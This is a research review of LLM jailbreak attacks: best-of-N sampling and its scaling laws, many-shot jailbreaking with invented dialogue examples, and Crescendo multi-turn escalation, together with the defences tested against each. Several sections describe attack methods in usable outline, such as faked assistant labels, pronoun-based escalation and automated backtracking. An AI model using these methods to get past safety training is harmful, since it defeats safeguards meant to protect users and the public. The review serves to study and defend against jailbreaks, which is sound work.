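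The 12.04 figure comes from a deliberately naive baseline, not from the curve that Hughes and colleagues fitted. The baseline treats each request's observed success rate as its true p. If a request fails in all 100 attempts, it gets p = 0, and the baseline predicts that it will never succeed. But a request with p = 0.2% has an 82% chance of failing in all 100 attempts and an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. Any method that allows for such requests should easily beat the baseline.

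The average also makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because it includes one combination where the attack had already broken everything and both forecasts were exactly right. For random text changes, the attack this law was meant to describe, the average error over the four combinations was 2.8 points. The worst forecast was 83% for GPT-4.1-mini with the stricter judge, when the true figure was 89%. The forecasts are still useful and can be made for a tenth of the cost.

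### How a weaker attack can overtake a stronger one

ASR@1 depends only on the average p, while ASR@N for large N depends on the most resistant requests, so an attack can do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

An attack that always works on 30% of requests and never works on the rest would have an attack success rate of 30% however many attempts the attacker makes. An attack with an independent 5% chance of working on each attempt, whatever the request, would start at 5% but pass 30% on the seventh attempt and reach 99% after a hundred.

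Random text changes overtook ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini by the fifteenth attempt. Feng and colleagues measured success rates of 93% for random changes and 75% for ADV-LLM after 1,000 attempts. Their version of ADV-LLM was trained against Llama 3 8B, and it succeeded on every request against the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, according to one of the judges. Its suffixes may have carried over to GPT-4.1-mini for some requests and hardly at all for others, which would explain why it led early but levelled off at a lower success rate.

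Nguyen and colleagues report a larger reversal on Vicuna, but it is harder to interpret. A method that repeatedly rewords the request succeeded on 64% of requests, against 32% for one that hides the request in a nested story. The rewording method was allowed 25 answers per request and the story method one. When both were allowed at most five, the story method led by 66% to 16%. However, the rewording method was also cut from five separate starting points to one, so we can't tell how much of its fall was due to having fewer answers.

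The best attack for someone who can send three messages may therefore be a poor choice for someone who can send three thousand. The only way to see where the attacks change rank is to compare their success rates across the full range of attempts.

### The dispute over the power law

Researchers agree that success rises with the number of attempts, N, and that differences between requests slow the rise. They disagree about whether the rise follows a power law.

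Biroli argues that the exponent isn't constant. In tests on small open models, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times as many attempts would leave 79% of the remaining requests unbroken, and with an exponent of 2 they would leave 1%. Some drift at low N is consistent with the Beta model, which becomes a power law only when N is large. But the model's exponent should then level off at α, and Biroli found no sign of that.

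Biroli uses a log-normal distribution instead, in which the logarithm of p follows a bell curve. It has fewer extremely resistant requests than the Beta distribution, so predicted success rises faster at high N. Biroli used at most 100 altered versions per request to predict the share of requests that would survive up to 10,000. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models, compared with about 1.7 and 2 for the Beta model.

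The log-normal model might also explain why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the models that broke most often. They had noticed that success on GPT-4o seemed to rise slightly faster than a power law. An error of this size often matters little in practice. On the smaller Qwen model, the two forecasts diverged only after the surviving share had fallen below one in a thousand, where doubling or halving that share changes the ASR by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The error would matter more for estimating how many attempts the last few requests would need to succeed.

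Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose that the form of the law depends on the strength of the attack. Without an added adversarial suffix, they find the familiar power law. With a strong suffix on a weak model, they find an additional exponential term:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN).

In their theory, μ is above zero when even the safest request has some minimum chance of getting a harmful answer. If that minimum were 0.1% per attempt, fewer than one request in 20,000 would be expected to go 10,000 attempts without a harmful answer. They saw the exponential term on Llama 3.2 3B, but GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to a power law even under attack.

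Biroli thinks the exponential term comes from the limited size of the test set. Once the attack has succeeded on every request but the hardest, the curve describes that request alone, and the chance that a single request resists every attempt always falls exponentially. When Biroli took random subsets of the requests, the exponential stretch began later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts. This result can't easily rule out Halder and colleagues' account, though, because a stronger attack raises p for the hardest request and so makes the exponential stretch begin sooner under either explanation.

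Zhang and colleagues found a different problem with the Beta model when they applied it to their attack on SAGE, a defence that asks a model to assess each request first. Many requests had failed on all 100 attempts, so they added a group with p exactly zero. The fit was still too low, giving ASR@100 as 55%, 19% and 9% on three models for which they had measured 67%, 22% and 15%. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely, and one Beta curve couldn't describe both groups. They therefore made no predictions beyond 100 attempts. They had also fitted the curve by a different method from Feng and colleagues, so their finding is a reason for caution about attacks on defended models more than a refutation of the original results.

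For now, forecasting over a tenfold range of attempts seems reasonable when the changes to a request are random, if someone has checked the fit on the attempts already made. Longer forecasts depend on the shape of the distribution near p = 0, where data is scarcest.

### Does every request fall in the end?

Hughes and colleagues suggest that best-of-N "may eventually jailbreak any target request", though they add that this needs confirming at much larger N. The fitted curves can't show whether this is true, because the Beta and log-normal models both assume that every request has a per-attempt success probability p above zero. Both therefore predict that every request will be jailbroken given unlimited attempts.

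Results differ on whether enough attempts will break every request. After 10,000 attempts, about 35 of the 159 requests were still unbroken on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 80 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Schaeffer and colleagues report that every request was broken on Llama 3 8B, and that this is why its curve rose faster than a power law. That result depends on who judges the answers, because Hughes and colleagues reviewed answers by hand and put the ASR for a Llama model of that size at 94%. In Biroli's tests, up to 43 of 400 requests were never broken according to the stricter judges.

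A run of failed attempts puts an upper limit on p but can't show that p is zero. If 100 attempts at a request all fail, we can be 95% confident that p is below about 3%. After 10,000 failures, the limit is about 0.03%. The group with p = 0 in Zhang and colleagues' model therefore doesn't prove that some requests can never succeed.

A language model that picks its words at random gives almost any text some chance of appearing, so p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, may never be exactly zero. But if p is one in a million, an attacker needs about 700,000 attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. A provider doesn't need to make p zero if it can make the required number of attempts too expensive or too conspicuous.

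### How judge errors build up

The same formula gives the chance of at least one false success, with the judge's false-positive rate in place of p, as long as the mistakes are independent. A false-positive rate of 0.1% produces at least one false success in 63% of runs of 1,000 attempts. Over 10,000 attempts, a false success is practically certain, so a perfectly safe model would appear to have an ASR of almost 100%. Keeping the risk below 5% over 10,000 attempts requires a judge that wrongly flags no more than about one harmless reply in 195,000.

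Real mistakes probably cluster on certain requests and kinds of reply, which would make the total somewhat lower. Even so, Nguyen and colleagues' repeated requests to Llama 2 show how much the choice of judge matters:

| Judge | Requests with at least one success in 100 tries |
|---|---|
| Keyword check (any reply without a stock refusal phrase counts) | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with written grading rules | 50% |
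| One researcher, informally | about 42% |

Some replies that passed the looser checks were incoherent text containing words from the request. Requests translated into less common languages caused a similar problem. This attack had an ASR of 96% under the keyword check and 2.7% under the Qwen3 judge. The researchers read 50 of the replies from Vicuna, and in 31 of them the model had just translated the request back into English.

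False positives distort results most when real successes are rare. Suppose one reply in a thousand is harmful, and a judge catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless replies. Only about 8% of its flags will be correct. This helps explain how so few of the flags from one of Biroli's judges could be correct. That judge flagged 4.4% of replies, while the HarmBench judge flagged 0.3% of the same ones. Judges also miss harmful replies, which makes an attack look slower than it is. People found harm in about 3% of the replies that both judges had passed, although the sample was small and the true figure could be from 1% to 9%.

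*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a case in which best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks compared, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each ASR by the share of flags that were correct. The correction is rough because it treats a request with fifty flagged replies the same as a request with one. The finding casts doubt on large experiments that rely on an automatic judge alone, including the forecasts described above, though it doesn't undermine the main results of Hughes and colleagues, which people checked. In Feng and colleagues' tests, switching judges moved ASR@1000 for random text changes on Llama 3.1 8B from 88% to 98%, a much bigger difference than the average forecasting error.

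*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. With a 1% false-positive rate and 100 attempts, one false flag is unsurprising, but five or more would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. Collecting more flagged replies requires more sampling, but it gives a human reviewer several examples to compare.

### Harmful answers and useful answers

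Few of the harmful answers that Zhang and colleagues obtained would have been much use to an attacker. They had a model sort 469 successful answers from Llama 3.1 8B protected by SAGE, and it classed 53% as empty scaffolding, 35% as partly concrete and only 12% as having specific, usable details. The attack asked the target model to fill in a template, which encourages padding, so these proportions may not apply to other attacks.

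The same mathematics applies to usable answers, but p, the chance of success per attempt, is smaller. In this experiment, 4.7% of attempts produced an answer the judge counted as harmful, but only about 0.6% produced one with usable details. More attempts would probably yield usable answers to more requests, but an ASR curve that counts every harmful answer doesn't show how quickly that number would rise.

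How much this matters depends on the type of harm. Nguyen and colleagues point out that harassing text may do damage by itself, whereas help with a harmful activity may have to be correct and practical. An answer can look specific and convincing but still be wrong, and a grader that checks for named quantities and ordered steps may miss the error.

The attacker, like the judge, has to work out which answers are good. Bread recipes can be tested by baking them, but testing answers to a dangerous technical task could be slow, expensive or risky. A person who needed the chatbot's help may also not be able to recognize a good answer by reading it. Long tasks are harder still. If a project needs ten separate answers and each search has an 89% chance of finding one, the chance that all ten searches succeed is only about 31%, assuming they are independent.

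## Many-shot jailbreaking: filling a long prompt with examples

Many-shot jailbreaking fills a single long message with examples, rather than sending many messages as best-of-N sampling does. The technique became practical during 2023, when the largest context window (the amount of text a model can read at once) grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

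A model doing in-context learning picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, illustrate this with translation. If a prompt lists "bread: pain", "cheese: fromage" and "milk: lait" and ends with "apple:", a capable model will usually continue with "pomme", even without an instruction to translate into French. Researchers call each pair a shot. Models can pick up arithmetic and new kinds of reasoning task in the same way, so developers don't want to lose the ability.

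In a many-shot jailbreak, the pattern is an assistant answering questions that the model was trained to refuse. Suppose again that a company had trained its chatbot not to explain how to bake bread. The attacker collects several hundred questions about baking, each with a full answer, shuffles them and lays them out as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The attacker then adds the question they want answered at the end.

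The layout matters because chat models receive text with labels that separate the user's words from the assistant's. Ackerman and Panickssery explain that during training, text with the assistant's label usually shows the model following its rules, while text with the user's label can contain anything. An invented exchange uses the assistant's label, so the prompt resembles a record of the model already answering hundreds of similar questions.

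Anil and colleagues ran most of their tests on Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. They tried to make it answer requests connected with misuse, give yes-or-no answers that suggest a malign personality, and insult people who had asked ordinary questions. On all three tasks, the attack failed with five examples and worked with 256. On the misuse requests, the share of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On the other two, the model adopted the bad behaviour almost completely.

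About 128 examples were also enough for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, but that comparison used only the yes-or-no personality questions. A model that says it likes manipulation hasn't given anyone dangerous help, so the result is better evidence of how widely models follow patterns than of how readily they would explain something harmful. A separate part of the team also ran the attack on HarmBench with its own code. Against Claude 2.0, the attack succeeded more often than any other technique in the benchmark, sometimes by a wide margin.

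### The scaling law

Anil and colleagues found that the attack gained strength along a predictable curve:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C · n^(−α) + K.

This resembles the power law for best-of-N, except that n is the number of examples in one prompt rather than the number of separate attempts. The left side is the negative log-probability of a harmful answer, averaged over many requests. It is 4.6 when the probability is 1%, 0.69 when it is 50% and 0 when it is 100%, so lower values are better for the attacker.

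P is the probability that the model gives one particular harmful answer that the researchers chose in advance. Tracking P lets them see an attack getting stronger before the model has given any harmful reply. The law doesn't directly give an attack success rate, because a model can comply in many different words.

If K is 0, taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line:

log(negative log-probability) = log C − α · log n.

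C sets the height of the line, or its intercept. The higher it is, the more strongly the model resists when it has seen few examples. The exponent α sets how steeply the line falls, so a higher α means that the model learns faster as examples are added. If K is above zero, the negative log-probability can't fall below K, however long the prompt is.

The formula has no finite value at n = 0, so the intercept is strictly the value at one example. Anil and colleagues still use it to measure how likely the model is to misbehave with no examples.

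To find how many examples bring the negative log-probability down to some target L, we can set K to 0 and rearrange:

n = (C / L)^(1/α).

With α = 0.5, doubling C quadruples the number of examples, because that number depends on the square of C. The table shows this for a hypothetical one-word answer, since its probability is easy to read.

| Examples in the prompt | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 16, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.25 |
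|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 6% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 24% |
| 4,096 | 88% | 78% | 37% |

Doubling C makes the answer thousands of times less likely after one example, but the attacker can offset this with a prompt four times as long. Halving α doesn't change the one-example probability, but it helps the defender far more in long prompts, because the attacker then needs 4,096 examples instead of 64 to have a 37% chance of getting the answer.

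### Why ordinary safety training only delayed the attack

Anil and colleagues tracked the intercept and the exponent as Claude models went through ordinary safety training. Supervised training on good answers and reinforcement learning both raised the intercept, so harmful answers became less likely when the prompt contained no examples. Neither lowered the exponent, so adding examples weakened the models' resistance at the same rate as before.

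They then trained against the attack itself, fine-tuning a model to respond harmlessly to many-shot prompts with up to ten examples and testing it with up to 30. The intercept again rose and the exponent hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts gave the same result with a smaller version of Claude 2.0. In Anthropic's summary of the research, Anil and colleagues write that this kind of fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak".

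Making an attack need many more examples may be enough to stop it in practice. An attack that needs 4,000 examples fails if the model can only read 1,000. Anil and colleagues accept this for models with limited context windows, but they point out that an attacker can lower the intercept again by adding another jailbreak. One handwritten method raised the chance of a harmful answer at every prompt length they tested. GCG suffixes helped a great deal when the prompt contained no examples but much less in long prompts, perhaps because they work only in certain positions. Hughes and colleagues found that best-of-N sampling also combines well with many-shot prompts.

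Larger models seem to be more vulnerable. When Anil and colleagues compared Claude 2.0 models of several sizes, the larger ones tended to have higher exponents and to need fewer examples. This makes sense if the attack depends on in-context learning, which larger models often do better. Their vulnerability is also more concerning because they have more dangerous knowledge that an attacker could extract.

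The attack also worked when the researchers swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". On the insult task, these changes altered the intercept but left the exponent about the same, and seemed to make the attack slightly stronger. A filter that checks only for the standard labels would therefore miss working versions of the attack.

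### What the examples do to the model

Anil and colleagues suspect that the attack uses the same mechanism as useful in-context learning. They found that performance on six harmless question-answering tasks, including trivia and common-sense reasoning, improved along the same kind of power law. They also showed that a simplified mathematical model of how language models copy patterns can produce such laws. If the mechanism is shared, it may be hard to block the attack without making the model worse at learning from legitimate examples.

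The shape of the curve is fairly weak evidence for this, because other formulas fit it too. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted four formulas to seven open models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Each formula's average error was between 16% and 17% of the mean value, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant.

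One of the four formulas treats the model as working out which task it is doing. It starts with a prior, meaning an initial probability for each task, and updates this as it reads the examples. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, apply the same idea to a model with a safe mode and a harmful mode. If λ is the prior probability of the harmful mode and each example adds w units of evidence for it, then after k examples

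log-odds of the harmful mode = log(λ / (1 − λ)) + k · w.

If the harmful mode's prior is one in a million and w is 0.2, the two modes become equally likely after about 69 examples. Safety training that makes the harmful mode another million times less likely at the start, cutting the prior to one in a trillion, only doubles the number of examples the attacker needs, to about 138.

Arora and colleagues found this pattern when they compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions. The training lowered the estimated prior for harmful behaviour, but with enough examples that behaviour still prevailed. They suggest this training may be too small, relative to the original training, to change what the model knows about each task. They don't claim to have proved that language models reason this way, since formulas without the Bayesian assumption fit as well.

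Zhang, Mistry and colleagues looked for the two modes inside Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that accepts images and text. Two clusters described its internal states better than one, three or four. The team also tested commercial models. With text examples, the attack success rate on GPT-5.4 rose from 10.8% with no examples to 29.2% with four and 46.9% with twelve, and on Gemini 3.5 it rose from 19.3% with none to 50.5% with twelve.

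The first four examples added about as much on GPT-5.4 as the next eight, which doesn't look like equal pieces of evidence adding up steadily from a low starting point. A version of the researchers' theory discounts examples that resemble one another, which might explain the slowdown.

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe many-shot jailbreaking as a temporary form of fine-tuning, in which reading each example pushes the model in roughly the direction that training on it would. They recorded the internal state of two small open models as each model read the same harmful question after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 examples. With more examples, the internal state moved step by step from the region typical of harmful questions towards the region typical of harmless ones.

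The drift is a useful observation, but the formula for the push doesn't fully explain it. The formula averages over the examples instead of adding them up, so taken literally, it predicts the same size push from 16 similar examples as from one. The growth with more examples must come from something the formula leaves out.

### Whether the examples have to be harmful

An attacker who wants dangerous information may not have examples of it to put in the prompt. Anil and colleagues therefore tested whether examples on other subjects could get Claude 2.0 to help with deception. Examples about discrimination alone failed, but a mixture of every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. The researchers suggest that a long and varied enough prompt might become a universal jailbreak, though they didn't build one.

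Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, doubt that the content of the prompt matters much. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful examples, harmless examples, ordinary prose or meaningless text, and tested them on open Llama and Qwen models. On the Llama models, harmless examples worked at least as well as harmful ones, and repeating a single example worked better than using hundreds of different ones. The total length of the prompt mattered more than the number of examples, but the success rate peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and then recovered near the maximum length.

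These results are hard to compare with the original attack because most of the prompts began with an instruction to misbehave. With a harmless instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt neared its maximum length. The experiments may mainly show how long text affects a different jailbreak, the instruction to misbehave.

Other evidence suggests that content does matter. The attack failed on Claude 2.0 when the examples all came from one unrelated category, but the same number of varied examples worked. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues kept the number of examples at eight and changed how many were harmful. On GPT-5.4, the attack success rate with text rose from 12% when a quarter of the examples were harmful to 36% when all were.

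Long prompts may weaken safety training in general, with harmful examples adding to the effect. This fits Kim and colleagues' test of Llama 3.1 8B before instruction training, in which only harmful examples made the model more vulnerable. The surprising effect of harmless text appeared only after instruction training, so it may be a side effect of that training.

The studies' findings also differ on whether mixing topics helps. Kim and colleagues found no consistent benefit, while in tests by Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, success on GPT-5.4 rose from 26% with one harmful category to 42% with eight. Kim and colleagues point out that their examples came from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues generated new ones. The attack will be harder to prepare if it works best with harmful material the model hasn't seen before.

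### What an attacker needs

Many-shot jailbreaking requires no knowledge of how language models work, but it takes some preparation. Anil and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions but hasn't had safety training, to write their examples. The public can't use Anthropic's internal models but can download open ones that behave similarly. Kim and colleagues think the effort of producing hundreds of examples limits the attack's practical use.

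Someone who already has a model without safety training could ask it the harmful question directly, so the attack only makes sense when the target knows something that model doesn't. The topic result makes such an attack more plausible, because a weak model could write varied examples on subjects it understands, and the attacker could then use them in a prompt to a stronger model. Once someone has published a working set of examples, other attackers don't need to write their own.

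The basic attack also needs an API, but someone using an ordinary chat app could paste the whole invented conversation into the message box with made-up labels. Ackerman and Panickssery tested something close to this by placing such conversations inside the user's message. With 48 examples on Llama 3.1 8B, nearly all attempts to get harmful answers failed, although the model had often complied when the examples used its real labels. Insults were easier to get, and between 54% and 73% of those replies were still inappropriate, according to two judge models.

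This suggests that an ordinary chat window offers some protection, though perhaps less than the test indicates. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the model, being so small, sometimes failed to interpret the unfamiliar labels. A stronger model would probably follow them more easily, and Anil and colleagues found that other labels worked well on Claude 2.0.

The claim that this attack needs no expertise is mostly right for someone who can use an API and find a ready-made set of examples, but it is less convincing for someone with only a chat app and no examples.

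### Defences against many-shot prompts

The simplest defence is a shorter context window, but that would also stop people from working with long documents. Researchers have mostly tried to change the prompt or train the model differently.

| Defence | Test | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of refusals before the prompt (Anil and colleagues) | Claude, 205 examples | 61% | 54% |
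| Warnings before and after the prompt (Anil and colleagues) | Claude, 205 examples | 61% | 2% |
| Fine-tuning on long attacks (Ackerman and Panickssery) | Llama 3.1 8B, 48 examples | 45% | 2% |
| One refusal after the question (Chen and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, 32 or 64 examples | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Safe examples added only to risky prompts (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues) | Qwen3-VL-8B, 8 examples | 53% | 24% |

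In the best-known result, adding warnings about jailbreaks to both ends of the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Anil and colleagues tested this defense on requests about deception and saw a similar effect with shorter prompts. They did not measure whether the warnings made the model less useful, and a warning would not be worth adding if it also led the model to refuse ordinary long requests.

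Position may explain why the warnings did so much better than the refusals, which came only at the beginning. Chen and colleagues tested this by moving one example of a refused request around a many-shot prompt on Llama 3.1 8B. The attack success rate was 58% with the example at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it after the user's question. The last text the model reads before answering seems to have an outsized effect.

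Their defence, SafeEnd, therefore adds the same refused request to the end of every prompt. It needs no training and added about 0.05 seconds to each reply in their tests. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it reduced the attack success rate from 10.5% to 4.2%. Scores on ordinary tasks barely changed, and refusals of harmless requests rose by less than two percentage points on the two small models they checked.

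The size of the improvement is less certain than it appears from these numbers, because the paper reports some of the same figures for different numbers of examples. The main results give 63.5% as the undefended rate on Llama with 32 examples, but the discussion of longer prompts gives that figure for 64. A figure for Qwen2.5 7B appears once for 32 examples and once for 256. The defence relies on fixed text, so an attacker who learned the text could try to write a prompt that told the model to ignore it.

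Zhang, Mistry and colleagues add safe examples more selectively, using a separate detector to estimate how risky each prompt is. The system leaves low-risk prompts alone, refuses the riskiest, and adds safe examples just before the question in uncertain cases. Adding the examples to every prompt lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's average score on ordinary tests from 72.1 to 70.3. The selective version kept it at 71.5 and blocked more attacks, though about a quarter still got through.

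#### Whether fine-tuning can lower the exponent

Ackerman and Panickssery reached a more hopeful conclusion about fine-tuning than Anil and colleagues did. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, some ordinary and some many-shot attacks that ended in a proper response. Some of the attacks used invented labels instead of the standard ones. After the training, extra examples helped the attacker less, and on some sets of questions they stopped helping.

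They credit the invented labels in their training data, but the length of the training attacks may matter just as much. Their training attacks on harmful questions had 8 to 49 examples, and they tested with up to 48. Anil and colleagues trained with up to 10 examples and tested with up to 30, to see whether the protection would extend to longer attacks than the model had seen. That test is harder, and probably more relevant for a model that can read a million tokens.

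Ackerman and Panickssery limited their prompts to 8,192 tokens. On one set of harmful questions, adding more examples still helped the attacker after training, and they estimated that jailbreaks would start working again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens.

The results ease the worry that any fix must damage useful in-context learning. The trained model was as good as the original at working out a number puzzle from examples alone, and it refused fewer harmless requests. However, two judge models preferred the style of the original's replies in long, ordinary conversations.

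Meta had already reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that similar training, which fine-tuned its models on safe replies to prompts full of unsafe examples, almost neutralised attacks with up to 256 examples. Later tests on Llama 3.1 8B are hard to reconcile with this result. Ackerman and Panickssery got harmful answers to nearly half of one set of questions with 48 examples, and Chen and colleagues reported a higher rate. Meta's result may hold for its larger models or its own test questions, but it doesn't seem to hold for the small model in general.

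### Newer models with long context windows

The plain attack has become much weaker against some commercial models. Chen and colleagues measured success rates of about 10% on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro without added defences. With 256 examples, the rates were 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3, and both rose as the prompts grew longer. The attack had consistently worked on Claude 2.0 at that length, though in a study that used different requests and judges.

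Zhang, Mistry and colleagues got the much higher rates on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 with only twelve examples, but they had also altered the text of those examples to make them more effective. Their results show that newer models still learn bad behaviour from a prompt, but not how those models would respond to hundreds of plain examples.

The full many-shot attack seems to have had little public testing on the strongest models of late 2026. Even 256 examples would fill only a small part of these models' context windows. If that many take up 70,000 tokens, a window of one million tokens has room for more than 3,500. A success rate of 10% that is still rising at 256 examples could level off soon afterwards or keep climbing, and we can only find out by testing longer prompts.

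## Crescendo: escalating over several turns

In Crescendo, the attacker has a real conversation with the model and gets it to write a history of compliance, whereas in a many-shot jailbreak the attacker invents that history. Russinovich and two colleagues at Microsoft published the attack in April 2024 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2025.

### How the conversation develops

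Suppose again that a company has trained its chatbot not to explain how to bake bread. The attacker opens with a question the chatbot has no reason to refuse, such as what people ate in medieval villages. The reply mentions several foods, including a rye loaf. The attacker asks about the loaf, then about the people who made it, then about whichever part of their work the last reply covered only briefly. These requests often use "it" or "that" instead of naming the forbidden thing. After a few turns, the chatbot has written most of the recipe, and the attacker asks it to turn its replies into an article.

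A filter that checks the user's messages one at a time is unlikely to catch the attack, because none of them asks for a recipe. Russinovich and colleagues see this as an advantage over earlier jailbreaks, which developers can filter once they know what to look for. A filter on the chatbot's replies is more likely to catch the attack, because the recipe eventually appears there.

If the chatbot refuses, the attacker backtracks and rewords the message. This retry also removes the refusal from the conversation the model reads. That may help the attacker, because if models tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies, a refusal left in the conversation would encourage more refusals.

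### Tests by hand

Russinovich and colleagues first tried the attack by hand on seven systems: ChatGPT with GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Gemini Ultra, Claude 2, Claude 3, and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. They used ten tasks, ranging from instructions for making a weapon to a profane rant about inflation. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of task and system, counting two on Gemini Pro where an output filter then blocked the text. The only failure was on Gemini Ultra.

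The testers allowed themselves up to four attempts per task, but each attempt could include many messages. They backtracked in most attempts, and when a chat site didn't allow editing, they started a new conversation. The results don't show how many messages each success took. We also can't tell how well a beginner would do, because the testers had invented the attack.

### The automated version

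In Crescendomation, the automated version, GPT-4 plays the attacker. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes the next message, using a description of the method, examples of past successes and notes on the conversation so far.
2. The target model replies.
3. A judge checks whether the reply is a refusal. If it is, the program deletes the message from the conversation but keeps a note of it for the attacker model.
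4. If the target didn't refuse, two more judges assess how much of the task the reply completes, and the attacker model sees the result.

A run had up to ten rounds and ten backtracks, and the researchers made ten independent runs per task.

The judges were also GPT-4. The first sometimes found that a reply had completed the task but didn't label it a success, because the reply broke safety rules. The second judge reviewed the first one's reasoning and could overturn its verdict. Russinovich and colleagues say the second judge also made mistakes, though far fewer. They don't give an error rate. They checked the highest-scoring replies by hand and ran the outputs through two commercial moderation services, neither of which covers misinformation.

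#### Comparison with other attacks

The main comparison used 50 requests from AdvBench. Besides PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking, it included two other attacks that work through conversation. The Contextual Interaction Attack plans all its questions in advance, while Chain of Attack refines its messages as it goes.

| Attack | GPT-4, average run | GPT-4, any of ten runs | Gemini Pro, average run | Gemini Pro, any of ten runs |
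|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| Chain of Attack (default settings) | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

The paper's abstract gives Crescendo's lead over other attacks as 29–61% on GPT-4 and 49–71% on Gemini Pro. These figures are fractions of Crescendo's own success rate, not percentage points. On GPT-4, it beat PAIR by 16.2 points, which is 29% of Crescendo's 56.2% success rate. In percentage points, its lead was 16 to 34 on GPT-4 and 40 to 59 on Gemini Pro.

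The comparison probably favors Crescendo slightly. The researchers couldn't get the recommended open model to write examples for the many-shot attack, so they took 100 from an existing dataset, and a stronger set might have done better. The judges also assessed up to ten replies in each Crescendo run but only one in each many-shot run, which gave Crescendo more chances to produce a false success. The hand checks should have caught some of these.

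Crescendo also led on 100 randomly chosen HarmBench requests, again on GPT-4. It succeeded on 63.2% of requests in an average run, compared with 38.9% for many-shot jailbreaking. At least one of its ten runs succeeded on 91% of requests, compared with 70%. The researchers then completed the nine remaining requests by hand, so a skilled person could still do better than the program.

The automated attack usually didn't need a long conversation. Russinovich and colleagues recorded the fewest turns it needed for each of 15 tasks on each of five models, and most tasks averaged fewer than five turns. In 13 of the 75 combinations of task and model, the quickest success came with the first message. Most of those tasks involved misinformation, and the models seem to have had little resistance to them. These successes count towards Crescendo's success rate but provide no evidence about escalation.

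The researchers also replayed successful conversations on other models without changing the questions. This worked for most tasks, though less well than conversations written for the target model, and almost never for some of the harder ones. Some questions no longer made sense because they referred to things the new model hadn't written. An attacker therefore can't rely on a published conversation the way users once relied on forum prompts.

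### Why gradual requests work

Russinovich and colleagues think Crescendo exploits a model's tendency to follow patterns and to give extra weight to recent text, especially text it wrote itself. They tested this on Llama 2 70B with a three-message conversation designed to get a paragraph containing a swear word. The first message asked for a short history of English profanity, the second asked for a history of one swear word, and the third asked for a paragraph using that word, which the message called "it".

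The researchers measured how likely the model was to begin its reply with "Sure", which usually meant it would comply, or "I", which usually began a refusal. They didn't count finished paragraphs.

| Messages sent | Chance that the model complies with the last one |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First, then second | 99.99% |
| Second, then third | 17.3% |
| All three | 99.9% |
| All three, with the last one naming the word | Under 1% |

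The opening question had a large effect on compliance with both later requests. Extra tries can't explain this, because the figures are probabilities for a single reply. The researchers also added the model's previous reply one sentence at a time. The chance of compliance generally rose with each sentence, except when a sentence mentioned that the word was controversial. The chance still reached 100% after they removed the most influential sentence, so the effect came from the reply as a whole.

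It is less clear that the model had to write the text itself, because the researchers didn't test what would happen if the user supplied the same history. In a separate test, they wrote increasingly angry sentences, and these also made Llama 2 more likely to swear, so related text may have much the same effect whoever wrote it.

In the last row of the table, the request named the word, and the model refused almost every time even though the earlier conversation was the same. Saying "it" may also work, then, because it hides the request from safety training that reacts to explicit wording. Momentum and concealment could both play a part, and we can't tell from this experiment how much each contributes. The experiment also covers only one mild task on one model, now several years old.

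Russinovich and colleagues compare the attack to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* describes research from the Wharton business school suggesting that many tactics that persuade people may also work on AI models. The comparison describes the behaviour reasonably well, but it doesn't establish a common cause. A language model could show the same pattern just because it learned to continue text in the direction it was already going.

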